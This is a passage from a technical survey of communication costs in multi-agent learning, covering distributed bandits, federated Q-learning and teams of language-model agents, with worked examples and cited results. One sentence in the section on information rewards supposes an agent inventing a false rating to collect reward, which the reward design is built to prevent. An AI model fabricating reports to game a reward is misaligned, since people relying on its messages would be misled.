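Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm, DIST-UCRL, solves the second problem with a trigger based on local counts. An agent starts a communication round when its new visits to some pair reach 1/M of the team's total at the last round. Suppose ten agents had visited a pair 1,000 times in total at the last round. The first agent to make 100 new visits starts the next one, so the total can at most double between rounds. If all ten agents visit the pair equally often, the count grows from 1,000 to a million in ten rounds. If only one agent visits it, the count grows by 10% per round and the same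 increase takes about 72 rounds.

This is why the number of agents, M, appears in the bound on the number of rounds, which is proportional to MSA log(MT) for S states and A actions. Agarwal and colleagues prove that regret still grows as √(MT), and in their tests DIST-UCRL performed about as well as a version that communicated at every step. But each round can involve a lot of data, because every agent reports a count for each combination of state, action and next state. For a robot in the two rooms, that is 21 × 4 × 21 = 1,764 numbers. The method also assumes that all agents stop and synchronise as soon as one of them calls a round.

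### When there are too many states to count

An agent with a camera may never see exactly the same image twice, so visit counts are useless to it. One alternative is linear function approximation, which describes each state and action by a list φ of d numbers, called features, and estimates values as weighted sums of them. The agent then keeps a matrix in place of the counts:

Λ = λI + Σ φφᵀ

The sum runs over all observations, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive constant. The determinant of Λ measures how much the agent has learned across all directions of the feature space. If d is 2 and Λ is diagonal with entries 100 and 4, its determinant is 400. Four more observations of the first feature raise the determinant only to 104 × 4 = 416, while four more of the second, rarer feature double it to 100 × 8 = 800. An agent that synchronises when the determinant has grown by a fixed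 factor therefore reports when it has learned something new. If each feature represents one state-action pair, the diagonal contains the visit counts, and doubling any count roughly doubles the determinant.

With ten-dimensional feature vectors of length at most 1 and λ = 1, the determinant can double at most 166 times over a million observations.

*Distributed Bandit Learning* (2019) applies this idea to linear bandits, where each decision stands alone and its expected reward is a weighted sum of features. An agent calls a round when

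log(det V / det V_last) × (t − t_last) > D

V is the agent's matrix now, V_last is the matrix after the last round, and t − t_last is the time since then. The threshold D is T log(MT)/(dM). Because of the time factor, even a modest gain in information eventually triggers a round. Only a few of the periods between rounds can be long, since they must all fit into T steps. Only a few can contain a large gain, since the determinant's total growth is bounded. Together, these limits keep the number of rounds on the order of d√M, however long the agents learn. For 16 agents and ten features, that is about 40 before constants. *Distributed Linear Bandits under Communication Constraints* (2022) proves a lower bound on the communication such agents need and presents an algorithm that matches it in order of magnitude, with regret as low as under full sharing.

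*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Min, He and colleagues, 2023) uses a determinant trigger for tasks with many steps. When an agent's own data meet the trigger's condition, the agent uploads them to a server and downloads what others have uploaded, while the other agents carry on. Some agents therefore work with older information, so Min and colleagues set the trigger to limit how far an agent can fall behind.

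About dHM² communications are provably enough, where d is the number of features, H is the number of steps per episode and M is the number of agents. Each upload or download counts as one communication. An earlier method that made agents take turns had a bound of dHM³. Agents also provably need at least about dM communications to do better than they would alone. The true requirement could lie anywhere between dM and dHM², which are 100 and 20,000 for ten features, 20 steps and ten agents, before constants and logarithms.

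### What a single round can achieve

Agents that communicate only once can learn faster than they would alone, but the speed-up is less than linear in the number of agents. Hillel, Koren and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove this for agents trying to find the best of several options, or arms, which give random rewards with unknown averages. With one round of communication at the end, k agents can learn about √k times as fast as one, and in general no method limited to one round can do better.

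Hillel and colleagues give each of k agents a random subset of 6n/√k of the n arms. A simple vote over all the arms doesn't help, because each agent would first have to solve the whole problem. Each agent uses half of its trials to find the best arm in its subset and the other half to measure that arm's average reward more precisely. It then reports the arm and the average. The team keeps the arms that more than √k agents chose and picks the one with the highest average.

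Suppose 3,600 agents face 1,000 arms. Each agent examines 100 arms, so about 360 agents have the best arm in their subset. The proof shows that at least 120 agents choose it on average, twice the threshold of 60. Each agent has a much easier problem than it would have working alone, but enough agents still agree on the best arm.

With more rounds, agents can drop bad arms as they learn. In Hillel and colleagues' algorithm, agents in round r remove every arm that is worse than the best by more than 2⁻ʳ. Finding an arm within ε = 0.01 of the best takes about seven rounds, and the speed-up is then proportional to k, the number of agents.

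Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, work out what happens in between when the agents know in advance how much time they have. With R − 1 exchanges, K agents can achieve a speed-up of about K^((R−1)/R). For 100 agents, leaving out logarithmic factors, this gives:

| Exchanges | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 22 |
| 3 | 32 |
| 4 | 40 |

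K agents need at least on the order of ln K / ln ln K communication rounds to learn nearly K times as fast as one agent, and ln K rounds are enough. For 100 agents, these values are about 3 and 5.

If the agents must instead reach a given level of confidence and have no fixed deadline, the number of rounds depends on the difference Δ between the two best arms, and about ln(1/Δ) rounds are enough. When Δ is one in a million, that is about 14 rounds, compared with 5 for 100 agents with a deadline. Tao and colleagues conclude that knowing the right time budget can reduce the number of rounds.

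### Why Q-learning needs more than one average

In federated Q-learning, agents learn a table of action values from their own data, and a server averages their tables from time to time. Salgia and Chi (2024), in *The Sample-Communication Complexity Trade-off in Federated Q-Learning*, prove that adding agents doesn't improve the worst-case error unless there are at least about 1/(1 − γ) communication rounds, where γ is the discount factor. This bound leaves out constants and a logarithmic factor. It is about 10 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99, so agents that look further ahead need more rounds.

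Each update takes the highest of several uncertain estimates, which biases the result upward. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and an agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5. If 100 agents each take the maximum and then average the results, they still get about 0.5, because they all have the same upward bias. If they average their estimates before taking the maximum, the error falls to about 0.06. The agents therefore have to communicate before their local updates build up too much of this bias.

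When agents only evaluate a fixed policy, they don't take a maximum, so their errors cancel when they average their estimates. This is why earlier studies found that a single round of communication gives a linear speed-up for policy evaluation.

Salgia and Chi also present an algorithm, Fed-DVR-Q, that matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors and has a linear speed-up. Between rounds, each agent makes one large update based on many observations instead of many small, noisy updates, so little bias builds up. The agents also round their numbers before sending them, which makes this the first such algorithm with a bound on the number of bits.

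In a test with three states and two actions, increasing the number of agents from 5 to 25 reduced the observations per agent proportionally, while communication stayed the same. But the proven number of rounds is much larger than 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.1, the formula with its constants gives more than 1,000 rounds. Salgia and Chi also assume that every agent has a simulator from which it can sample any state and action.

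Agents without a simulator have to reach a state before they can learn about it, and they lose reward if they explore badly. In this setting, the FedQ-Hoeffding algorithm has agents communicate when one agent's new visits to a state and action at a given step reach 1/(MH(H+1)) of the earlier total. The worst-case number of rounds is proportional to MH³SA log T.

*Gap-Dependent Bounds for Federated Q-Learning* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2025) shows that the same algorithm needs far fewer rounds in the long run if the best action in each state is clearly better than the rest. The term that grows with log T is then proportional to H² and does not depend on M, S or A. For ten agents in a task with five steps, three states and two actions, the multiplier of log T falls from 7,500 to 25, ignoring constant factors. Regret also grows with log T instead of √T.

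Once the agents mostly follow the best policy, they visit the same states in stable proportions. Their visit counts then grow together, so one communication round is enough for all of them. The result requires an essentially unique best policy and random starting states. In tests with two states and two actions, the number of rounds late in training rose at nearly the same rate for 2, 4, 6 and 8 agents. Early exploration still requires more rounds as the number of agents (M), states (S) or actions (A) increases.

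### Learning to act together

Data become outdated faster when agents share an environment. What a robot learned about the doorway applies only while its teammate keeps behaving the same way.

A standard remedy is importance sampling, which weights each old observation by its probability under the current policies divided by its probability under the old ones. Suppose a teammate used to go right 10% of the time and now goes right 90% of the time. Each old observation in which it went right now counts nine times, and each one in which it went left counts one ninth. With three such teammates, all three went right in only one old observation in 1,000, but that one now counts 729 times and supplies nearly three quarters of the total weight, so the estimate is unreliable.

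Xiong and Singh, in *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication Constraints*, get round this by collecting data for policies that the agents haven't adopted yet. They begin with potential games, one-step games in which any change an agent makes alone affects its own reward exactly as much as it affects a common function. A team with one shared reward is a special case. The agents update their policies by

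πᵢ(a) ← πᵢ(a) × exp(η ℓᵢ(a)), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

Here η is the step size and ℓᵢ(a) is the average reward of action a against the others' current policies. The method works as follows:

1. The agents estimate ℓᵢ(a) for their current policies.
2. They predict their policies t′ updates ahead by assuming that ℓᵢ(a) stays the same, which means multiplying each probability by exp(η t′ ℓᵢ(a)).
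3. They raise very small probabilities to a common minimum. Many predicted policies then become identical, so the agents need data for only a few.
4. They act according to each distinct predicted policy and record the rewards.
5. In a single communication round, they share all these data and their current policies.
6. They continue to update without messages. At each update, they reweight the data from the policy they predicted for that moment. Each agent can also calculate the others' updates, because it has the same data.
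7. They start a new round when some action's estimated value has changed too much since the last one, or when a time limit runs out.

For example, suppose an agent initially chooses between two actions with equal probability. The agents predict that after ten updates it will choose the first action 88% of the time, but it actually does so 91% of the time. Reweighting data from the predicted policy requires weights of 1.03 and 0.76, which are close to 1, whereas data from the old policy would require weights of 1.82 and 0.18.

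Xiong and Singh prove that the method needs on the order of ε^(−3/4) communication rounds and ε^(−11/4) samples. The agents make about 1/ε updates, and each round's predictions remain usable for about ε^(−1/4) of them, which gives the number of rounds. Each round requires about 1/ε² samples per predicted policy, which gives the number of samples. At ε = 0.01, this is about 32 rounds and 316,000 samples before constants, or about one round every three updates. An earlier method that Xiong and Singh list, with a rate of ε⁻³, would need a million communications.

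The constants are large, however. For n agents and rewards of at most 1, the proof guarantees that no agent could gain more than 28nε(1 + 1/(cΔ))² by changing its policy alone. Here c is the smallest probability that an agent ever gives to its best actions during learning, and Δ is the smallest lead of a best action over the next best. Even with two agents and the most favourable values, c = Δ = 1, this bound is 224ε. At ε = 0.01 it is 2.24, which rules nothing out because the largest possible reward is 1. Lowering the bound to 0.01 requires an ε of about 0.000045, which raises the rate to about 1,800 rounds. The proof also requires c and Δ to stay above zero throughout learning, which nobody can check in advance.

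For tasks with several steps, Xiong and Singh work backwards from the last step and treat each step as a potential game. The number of rounds depends on ε in the same way, but also grows with S²H³. In the doorway problem, with S = 441 joint states and H = 10 steps, this factor is about 194 million. In their model, every agent sees the full state, so the result doesn't cover robots that can't see each other.

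In experiments on a potential game with three agents and ten actions each, ten communication rounds over 5,000 episodes were enough to match agents that communicated in every episode. Agents did worse with the same ten rounds if they ignored the age of their data or if they reweighted data from the last actual policy.

Xiong and Singh also added their predictions to MAPPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on two simple movement tasks and three StarCraft maps. With rounds ten times as far apart, the agents learned more slowly but reached comparable final performance, while ordinary MAPPO failed at that interval. On the StarCraft maps, the longer intervals began only after the agents were winning 30% of their battles, so the savings exclude the earliest stage of learning. Each round also carries data for several predicted policies, so the total amount of data sent does not fall tenfold.

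### A stable plan can still be a bad one

When each agent learns a copy of the same task, regret and error measure how far the agents fall short of the best possible policy. Xiong and Singh give a weaker guarantee, that the agents reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, which they call an agent-wise local maximum in tasks with several steps. Such an equilibrium can perform poorly, and learning can lead agents to one that does.

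In Garrido-Merchán's game of 0s and 1s, suppose the team earns 10 if both agents choose 1, earns nothing if both choose 0, and loses 2 if they differ. At first, each agent chooses 1 with probability 0.1. Choosing 1 then earns 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 on average, and choosing 0 earns −0.2. Every update makes 0 more likely, until both agents always choose it and earn nothing. This outcome fully meets the guarantee. If both had started with a probability of 0.5, choosing 1 would have earned 4 on average and choosing 0 would have earned −1, so they would have learned to always choose 1 and earn 10.

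More communication wouldn't have helped the first pair, because their estimates were already correct. It makes an equilibrium more precise but doesn't lead agents to a better one. A team could look for the best plan by treating each combination of actions as one arm of a bandit. That is feasible for the three agents in the experiment, who have 1,000 combinations, but ten such agents would have 10 billion.

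Agents can also use communication to explore better. *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing* (Jiang, Ding and Lu, 2024) presents a method called MACE. At each training step, every agent sends the others one number that measures how unfamiliar its latest observation is. Each agent receives extra reward for the sum of these numbers and for actions that lead others to unfamiliar situations, such as stepping on a switch that opens a door for a teammate. The agents did well on three sets of tasks where rewards are rare. MACE reduces the size of messages but not the number of rounds, and Jiang and colleagues don't prove that the agents find the best joint plan.

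### Synchronising only when beliefs about feasibility change

Some tasks give no reward unless enough agents take part. *Cost of Structural Learning under Censored Feedback* (Ledford and Regli, 2026) studies teams that don't know how many agents each task requires. If three agents fail, they can't tell whether they were unlucky or too few. Agents that explore separately may therefore never discover a task that needs the whole team.

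In the D-TAC protocol, every agent runs the same planning program, so agents with the same beliefs make the same plan without negotiating. They synchronise when a task succeeds with fewer agents than they thought it needed, or when repeated failures suggest that it needs more. With M agents and K tasks, beliefs about the required numbers can change only about KM times, which limits these synchronisations however long the agents learn. The agents also synchronise at fixed intervals to update their estimates of how often each task succeeds.

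Ledford and Regli tested D-TAC with five agents on ten tasks for 10,000 steps, with a scheduled exchange every 50 steps. D-TAC used 4,303 messages, compared with 100,000 for a central coordinator, but its regret was about three times as high (13,700 against 4,500). Most of its messages came from the scheduled exchanges. They didn't test a team that used only the schedule, so the results don't show how much the event triggers contributed.

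The agents also gave up on a team size after five failures. If a task succeeds half the time with enough agents, five failures in a row happen 3% of the time. The regret proof for the central coordinator would require 27 failures in this case. Ledford and Regli give no regret guarantee for D-TAC itself.

### When agents keep their findings to themselves

All these methods assume that agents honestly share what they learn, but agents with separate rewards may not. *Human-in-the-loop Learning Through Decentralized Communication Mechanisms* (Hu and Duan, 2025) studies people who try out hotels or routes and can report their findings on a platform.

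People who care only about their next choice have no reason to hide what they find, but they explore too little because they stop as soon as anyone reports a better-than-average option. If half of all hotels are above average, ten travellers will almost always find one on the first day and stop looking. The platform can do better by blocking reports at first, so that each traveller has to search alone and the group can later choose the best of several hotels.

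People who plan ahead do the opposite. If a traveller reveals an excellent hotel, the others stop looking, so the traveller keeps it secret in the hope that they will find and report something even better. Hu and Duan prove that withholding useful findings until the last opportunity to share is an equilibrium. Until then, everyone relies on their own search and explores too much. Because nobody uses the earlier opportunities, the best scheme has a single sharing time, which the platform chooses to balance searching for better options against using the best one found.

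At that last opportunity, a traveller neither gains nor loses by sharing. Hu and Duan assume that everyone then shares, which is the best of many possible equilibria. In simulations based on the ratings of 825 hotels in Athens, the total reward per traveller over 50 days was 41.8 with a platform that was always open and at least 46.7 with a well-chosen sharing time.

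## Communication costs in teams of language-model agents

Developers also build teams whose agents are language models, which process text as tokens (words or parts of words). These agents can use ordinary sentences to tell their teammates what they have found. Communication mainly uses computation, because the sender has to generate every token and every recipient has to process it. Sending the text over a network takes almost no resources. *Beyond tokens* (2026) estimates that reading a message takes about as much computation as writing it. A single radio transmission reaches every robot in range, but each additional language model that reads a message requires more computation.

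### Counting the tokens

When one of n agents broadcasts a message of T tokens, it writes T tokens and the other n − 1 agents read T tokens each, so the team processes nT tokens. If every agent broadcasts, the total is n²T. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) limits each agent to reading messages from only k teammates, reducing the total to n(k + 1)T. The table shows the counts for ten agents, 200-token messages and k = 2.

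| Pattern | Tokens written | Tokens read | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent broadcasts | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Every agent broadcasts | 2,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| Every agent writes and reads two teammates | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |

The sparse pattern saves 70% here. In a team of 100 it would save 97%, with 60,000 tokens per round instead of 2 million.

These counts apply only if agents read each message once. But messages often stay in a shared history, and *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) points out that later agents then have to process the earlier messages again. If ten agents reread the whole discussion after each of five rounds, they read 270,000 tokens instead of 90,000. A system can avoid some of this reprocessing by storing the results of earlier processing. Agents can also share less, and in the same paper they did about as well when they shared only information about actions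 and the state of the task.

Messages can also be too short. *TeamGym* (2026) describes tests on 53 tasks built from legal documents, in which agents held different pieces of information. Raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens increased the success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, but a limit of 256 brought no further gain.

### Dense and sparse discussions

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024) had each agent read answers only from the agents it was linked to. This cut the input tokens for reasoning tasks by over 40% on average, and the sparse debates matched or outperformed fully connected ones. The links were fixed in advance, and the agents were not trained to communicate.

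That comparison lets the two teams use different amounts of computation. With equal computation, the sparse team could use the tokens it saves for more rounds. In the ten-agent example, three rounds in which each agent reads two teammates use fewer tokens than one round in which each agent reads all nine, so a fair test would compare those two setups.

*Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) examines whether learning the links is worthwhile. It compares several sparse patterns under a matched debate protocol, including one adapted from a method that learns which links to remove. It reports that a simple rule, in which each agent receives messages from different peers chosen at random, improves cost-efficiency. Random links are therefore a baseline that any learned communication graph should beat.

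*Agent Q-Mix* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the communication pattern. In each round, every agent chooses from a small set of communication actions, and these choices determine the communication graph. On MMLU-Pro, which consists of difficult exam questions, the team used 112,000 tokens. A single agent used 97,000, and other multi-agent methods used between 471,000 and 2.71 million. On competition mathematics problems, the trained team used 708,000 tokens, compared with 1.00 to 2.68 million for the alternatives. Its agents can communicate little on easy questions and more on hard ones, which a fixed graph doesn't allow.

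A group channel can reduce the number of messages without any training, but agents may use it badly. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), agents that scheduled meetings through a group channel needed 3 to 10 times fewer messages with one model and 20 to 25 times fewer with another. But by default the agents tried to answer every message, so they talked over one another, and one kept asking for information a teammate had already supplied. With the first model, success rates tended to fall, especially in larger groups.

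### Training agents to write less

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-GSPO*, put the cost of tokens directly into the reward. For a question x and a response y, the reward is

r(x, y) = r_task − λ_tok × tokens − λ_turn × turns − λ_rep × repetition

Here r_task measures success, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other terms penalise long messages, extra turns in the conversation and repeated content. Training repeats four steps:

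1. The model writes several responses to the same question.
2. The training procedure calculates the reward r for each response.
3. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. It makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A limit on the average change in probability per token keeps the update small.

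Suppose the penalty is 0.001 per token and the other two penalties are zero. Four invented responses would then give these values:

| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| Correct | 400 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Wrong | 50 | −0.05 | −0.70 |
| Wrong | 300 | −0.30 | −1.22 |

Training favors correct answers and, among those, shorter ones. A designer can also set a token budget and have λ_tok adjust automatically, by the same rule as the adjustable gate penalty.

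If all four answers are wrong, their rewards differ only through the length penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ_tok. Even a tiny penalty then pushes the model towards the shortest response as strongly as a large one would. Training therefore favours saying less on questions that are too hard for the team, even if a longer discussion might have helped.

Fan and colleagues compared their method with a single agent and with several teams that rely on prompting or fixed procedures. The table shows accuracy and total tokens on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

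| Method | MMLU | Tokens | GSM8K | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-GSPO | 84.1% | 0.92 million | 96.0% | 7.2 million |
| Debate | 83.7% | 1.5 million | 90.2% | 22 million |
| Progressive hints (PHP) | 83.4% | 2.6 million | 92.5% | 26 million |
| Changing team (DyLAN) | 80.2% | 1.2 million | 88.2% | 14 million |
| One agent, answering directly | 82.1% | 0.15 million | 85.4% | 3.5 million |

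The trained team used 39% fewer tokens than debate on MMLU and 67% fewer on GSM8K. But on MMLU it used six times as many tokens as a single agent and was only 2 points more accurate. When Fan and colleagues removed the token penalty, token use on MMLU nearly tripled and accuracy fell.

The closest competitor to Agent-GSPO, a method that prunes links, came within 0.2 points of it on both tests, but Fan and colleagues give no token counts for that method. They also say that every agent was based on gpt-4-1106-preview, a closed OpenAI model. Agent-GSPO has to change the model's weights, which outsiders can't do with that model, so it is unclear what they trained.

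In *Cost-Effective Communication* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), agents bid for the chance to speak. Each agent learns to base its bid on the value it expects its message to provide relative to the message's length. The auction chooses which agents speak, as the weights do in SchedNet, the earlier method that lets only a few agents broadcast.

Training can also make agents too quiet. *When2Speak* (2026) describes a model that learns when to join a group conversation. In a random batch of 32 examples, silence was correct in about 28, and the model quickly learned to always stay silent. The remedy was to train on equal numbers of examples where the model should speak and where it should stay silent. IC3Net's gate had the opposite problem in cooperative tasks, where it stayed open because agents received no reward for staying silent.

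A language model can also design a communication protocol without taking part in the task. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model refines the protocol of an ordinary reinforcement-learning team in a few steps between training phases. This takes about 70,000 tokens per training run, an estimated $0.23, and the agents use no language model while they act.

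### Rewarding useful information

A length penalty is the same for a useful message and a useless one of equal length. To distinguish them, training needs to estimate what each message contributed. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found few methods that do this explicitly.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, use a task in which they can calculate the contribution exactly. A table rates several options on several attributes as −1, 0 or +1, and the team must find the option with the highest total. Each agent sees only some of the ratings. From the ratings an agent knows, a program calculates the probability P that the correct option is best. The team's surprisal is

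Φ = −Σᵢ log₂ Pᵢ(correct option)

The reward for a message is the amount by which it reduces Φ. If a message raises the probability from ¼ to ½ for each of two listeners, the reward is 2 bits, before subtracting a small penalty for each rating an agent reports. Repeating something everyone knows brings no reward. The reward for a question is based on how much a truthful answer would reduce Φ.

An agent could invent a rating that happens to favour the correct option to earn the reward, so a statement earns a positive reward only if it is true and the agent had evidence for it. A true rating can also mislead at first, for example if the best option scores badly on one attribute. Chen and colleagues therefore don't punish agents for reporting a rating they have evidence for.

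After training, three small open models each improved on all seven collaboration tasks in the test, none of which they had seen before. They also achieved higher combined scores than models trained in the same environment with a reward only for the team's final result. The trained agents shared more of their private information, so the method improves the content of messages but doesn't necessarily save tokens.

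A message can also reduce a listener's surprisal without improving the team's return. If the listener's probability for the correct option rises from 0.6 to 0.9, surprisal falls by about 0.58 bits, but the listener would have chosen that option anyway.

### Is a team worth its tokens?

A single language model can often read everything a team would read, whereas a robot can't see through its teammate's camera. When one model can read everything, messages between agents can divide the work or help check it, but they can't supply missing information. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with teams on questions that require combining several facts. Given the same number of reasoning tokens, single agents matched or beat teams across three model families. The paper argues that information can get lost whenever one agent summarises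 its work for another.

In *Do More Agents Help?*, Lin (2026) found something similar with GPT-4.1 on ten tests of reasoning, coding and tool use. At most one of six multi-agent designs was more accurate on average than a matched single agent. The other five scored 2.6 to 11.3 points lower and had worse trade-offs between accuracy and cost. These teams followed set procedures and were not trained to communicate.

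A message is useless if the recipient will soon learn the same thing without it. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) gave agents a tool for messaging one another while they worked. With the tool, teams built on the two stronger models scored about the same, and teams built on the weakest model scored 4.4 to 7.1 points lower. Most messages were progress reports to a lead agent that received each worker's results anyway.

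### Sharing discoveries through a directory

Messages can help more when a task requires a series of discoveries. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where agents must work out the rules and goals by playing. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely solves these games, although newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve them easily. The agents in a team were identical and had no assigned roles. They wrote their findings, failures and scores to a shared directory and were instructed to adopt a teammate's approach only if it had clearly produced a better result. Their communication relied on prompting, without training in communication.

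| | Team of 3 | Team of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Games solved by the team | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Games solved by the same number of independent agents | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Independent agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |

In Park and colleagues' summary, a team of k agents performs about as well as 4k independent agents. The ratio was 4.3 for teams of three and 6.6 for teams of five. The gains came from a few games. Teams of five solved one game in 65% of attempts, though no agent solved it in 64 solo attempts. Most games went unsolved by both teams and solo agents.

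By the end of a run, a team had written nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents. But it took larger groups of independent agents to match the teams, and these groups wrote 3.8 times as many tokens as the team of three and 4.9 times as many as the team of five. These figures exclude the tokens agents read from the shared directory.

Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. A task has m stages, and agent i needs time X_ij to solve stage j. The completion times are

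T_independent = minᵢ Σⱼ X_ij and T_team = Σⱼ minᵢ X_ij

Suppose Agent 1 would need 2 hours for the first stage and 8 for the second, and Agent 2 would need 7 and 1. Working alone, the faster agent finishes in 8 hours. If they share each solution as soon as they find it, they finish in 2 + 1 = 3 hours. In this model, sharing progress adds no overhead and the agents keep searching independently. If they all copy the same approach, the team loses much of its advantage.

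Independent agents did better under two conditions:

- **Too little computation:** independent agents led until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. In tests on two games, Park and colleagues also divided one agent's allowance of moves among five teammates. The team then did worse than a single agent with the whole allowance.
- **No reliable measure of progress:** on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, agents often can't tell whether a partial solution is right. Two communicating agents succeeded on 60.7% of tasks, compared with 62.4% for the better of two independent attempts and 52.5% for one attempt. Park and colleagues ran only two team trials per task, so the small gap between the first two figures is uncertain.

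The experiments compare teams with and without communication. They don't test whether agents would have done as well if they had checked the directory less often or read only part of it.

### Agents that serve different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, considered people who share a limited resource and compared a single coordinator agent serving all of them with a team in which each person had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings, and teams produced worse results for the group than the coordinator in every setting. When agents based on Claude Opus 5 shared a computing budget, the team achieved 30% of the best possible value and the coordinator 64%. A team without messages achieved 7%, so communication helped but left the team far behind the coordinator.

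These results don't transfer directly to teams with one reward. Each agent had its own user's request and no built-in shared goal, so the gap reflects divided interests as well as poor communication. In another setting, where agents had to get code changes approved before a deadline, a team with a lead and a common order of priorities achieved 97% of the best possible value, compared with 92–93% for the coordinator.

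The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents. Anthropic reported a related problem in August 2026. As teams of coding agents grew from 10 to 80, a smaller share of their code changes made it into the shared project, and the drop was steep for two of the models.

Direct messages sometimes lowered teams' success rates. In a clinic where agents booked urgent appointments, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without direct messages and 69.5% with them. The teams without direct messages could still exchange information through shared patient notes.

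In the group orders, agents arranged shared meals and trips, and one user had a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order was sent the request in at least 94% of completed team runs but read it before ordering in only 47–67%. Messages waited in a queue while the agent was working, so it could order without seeing them. Teams honoured the request in 56–68% of runs if the agent had read it before ordering and in 19–36% if it hadn't.

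Paliskara and colleagues then repeated the failed runs with different rules. The table shows how often the new run honoured the request.

| Rule in the new run | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| The agent must read all waiting messages before ordering | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Because outcomes vary between runs, many failed runs succeeded when repeated without any change. Making agents read their messages first led a further 28% of the failed runs to succeed with Opus 5 and 32% with Sonnet 5, without requiring more messages.
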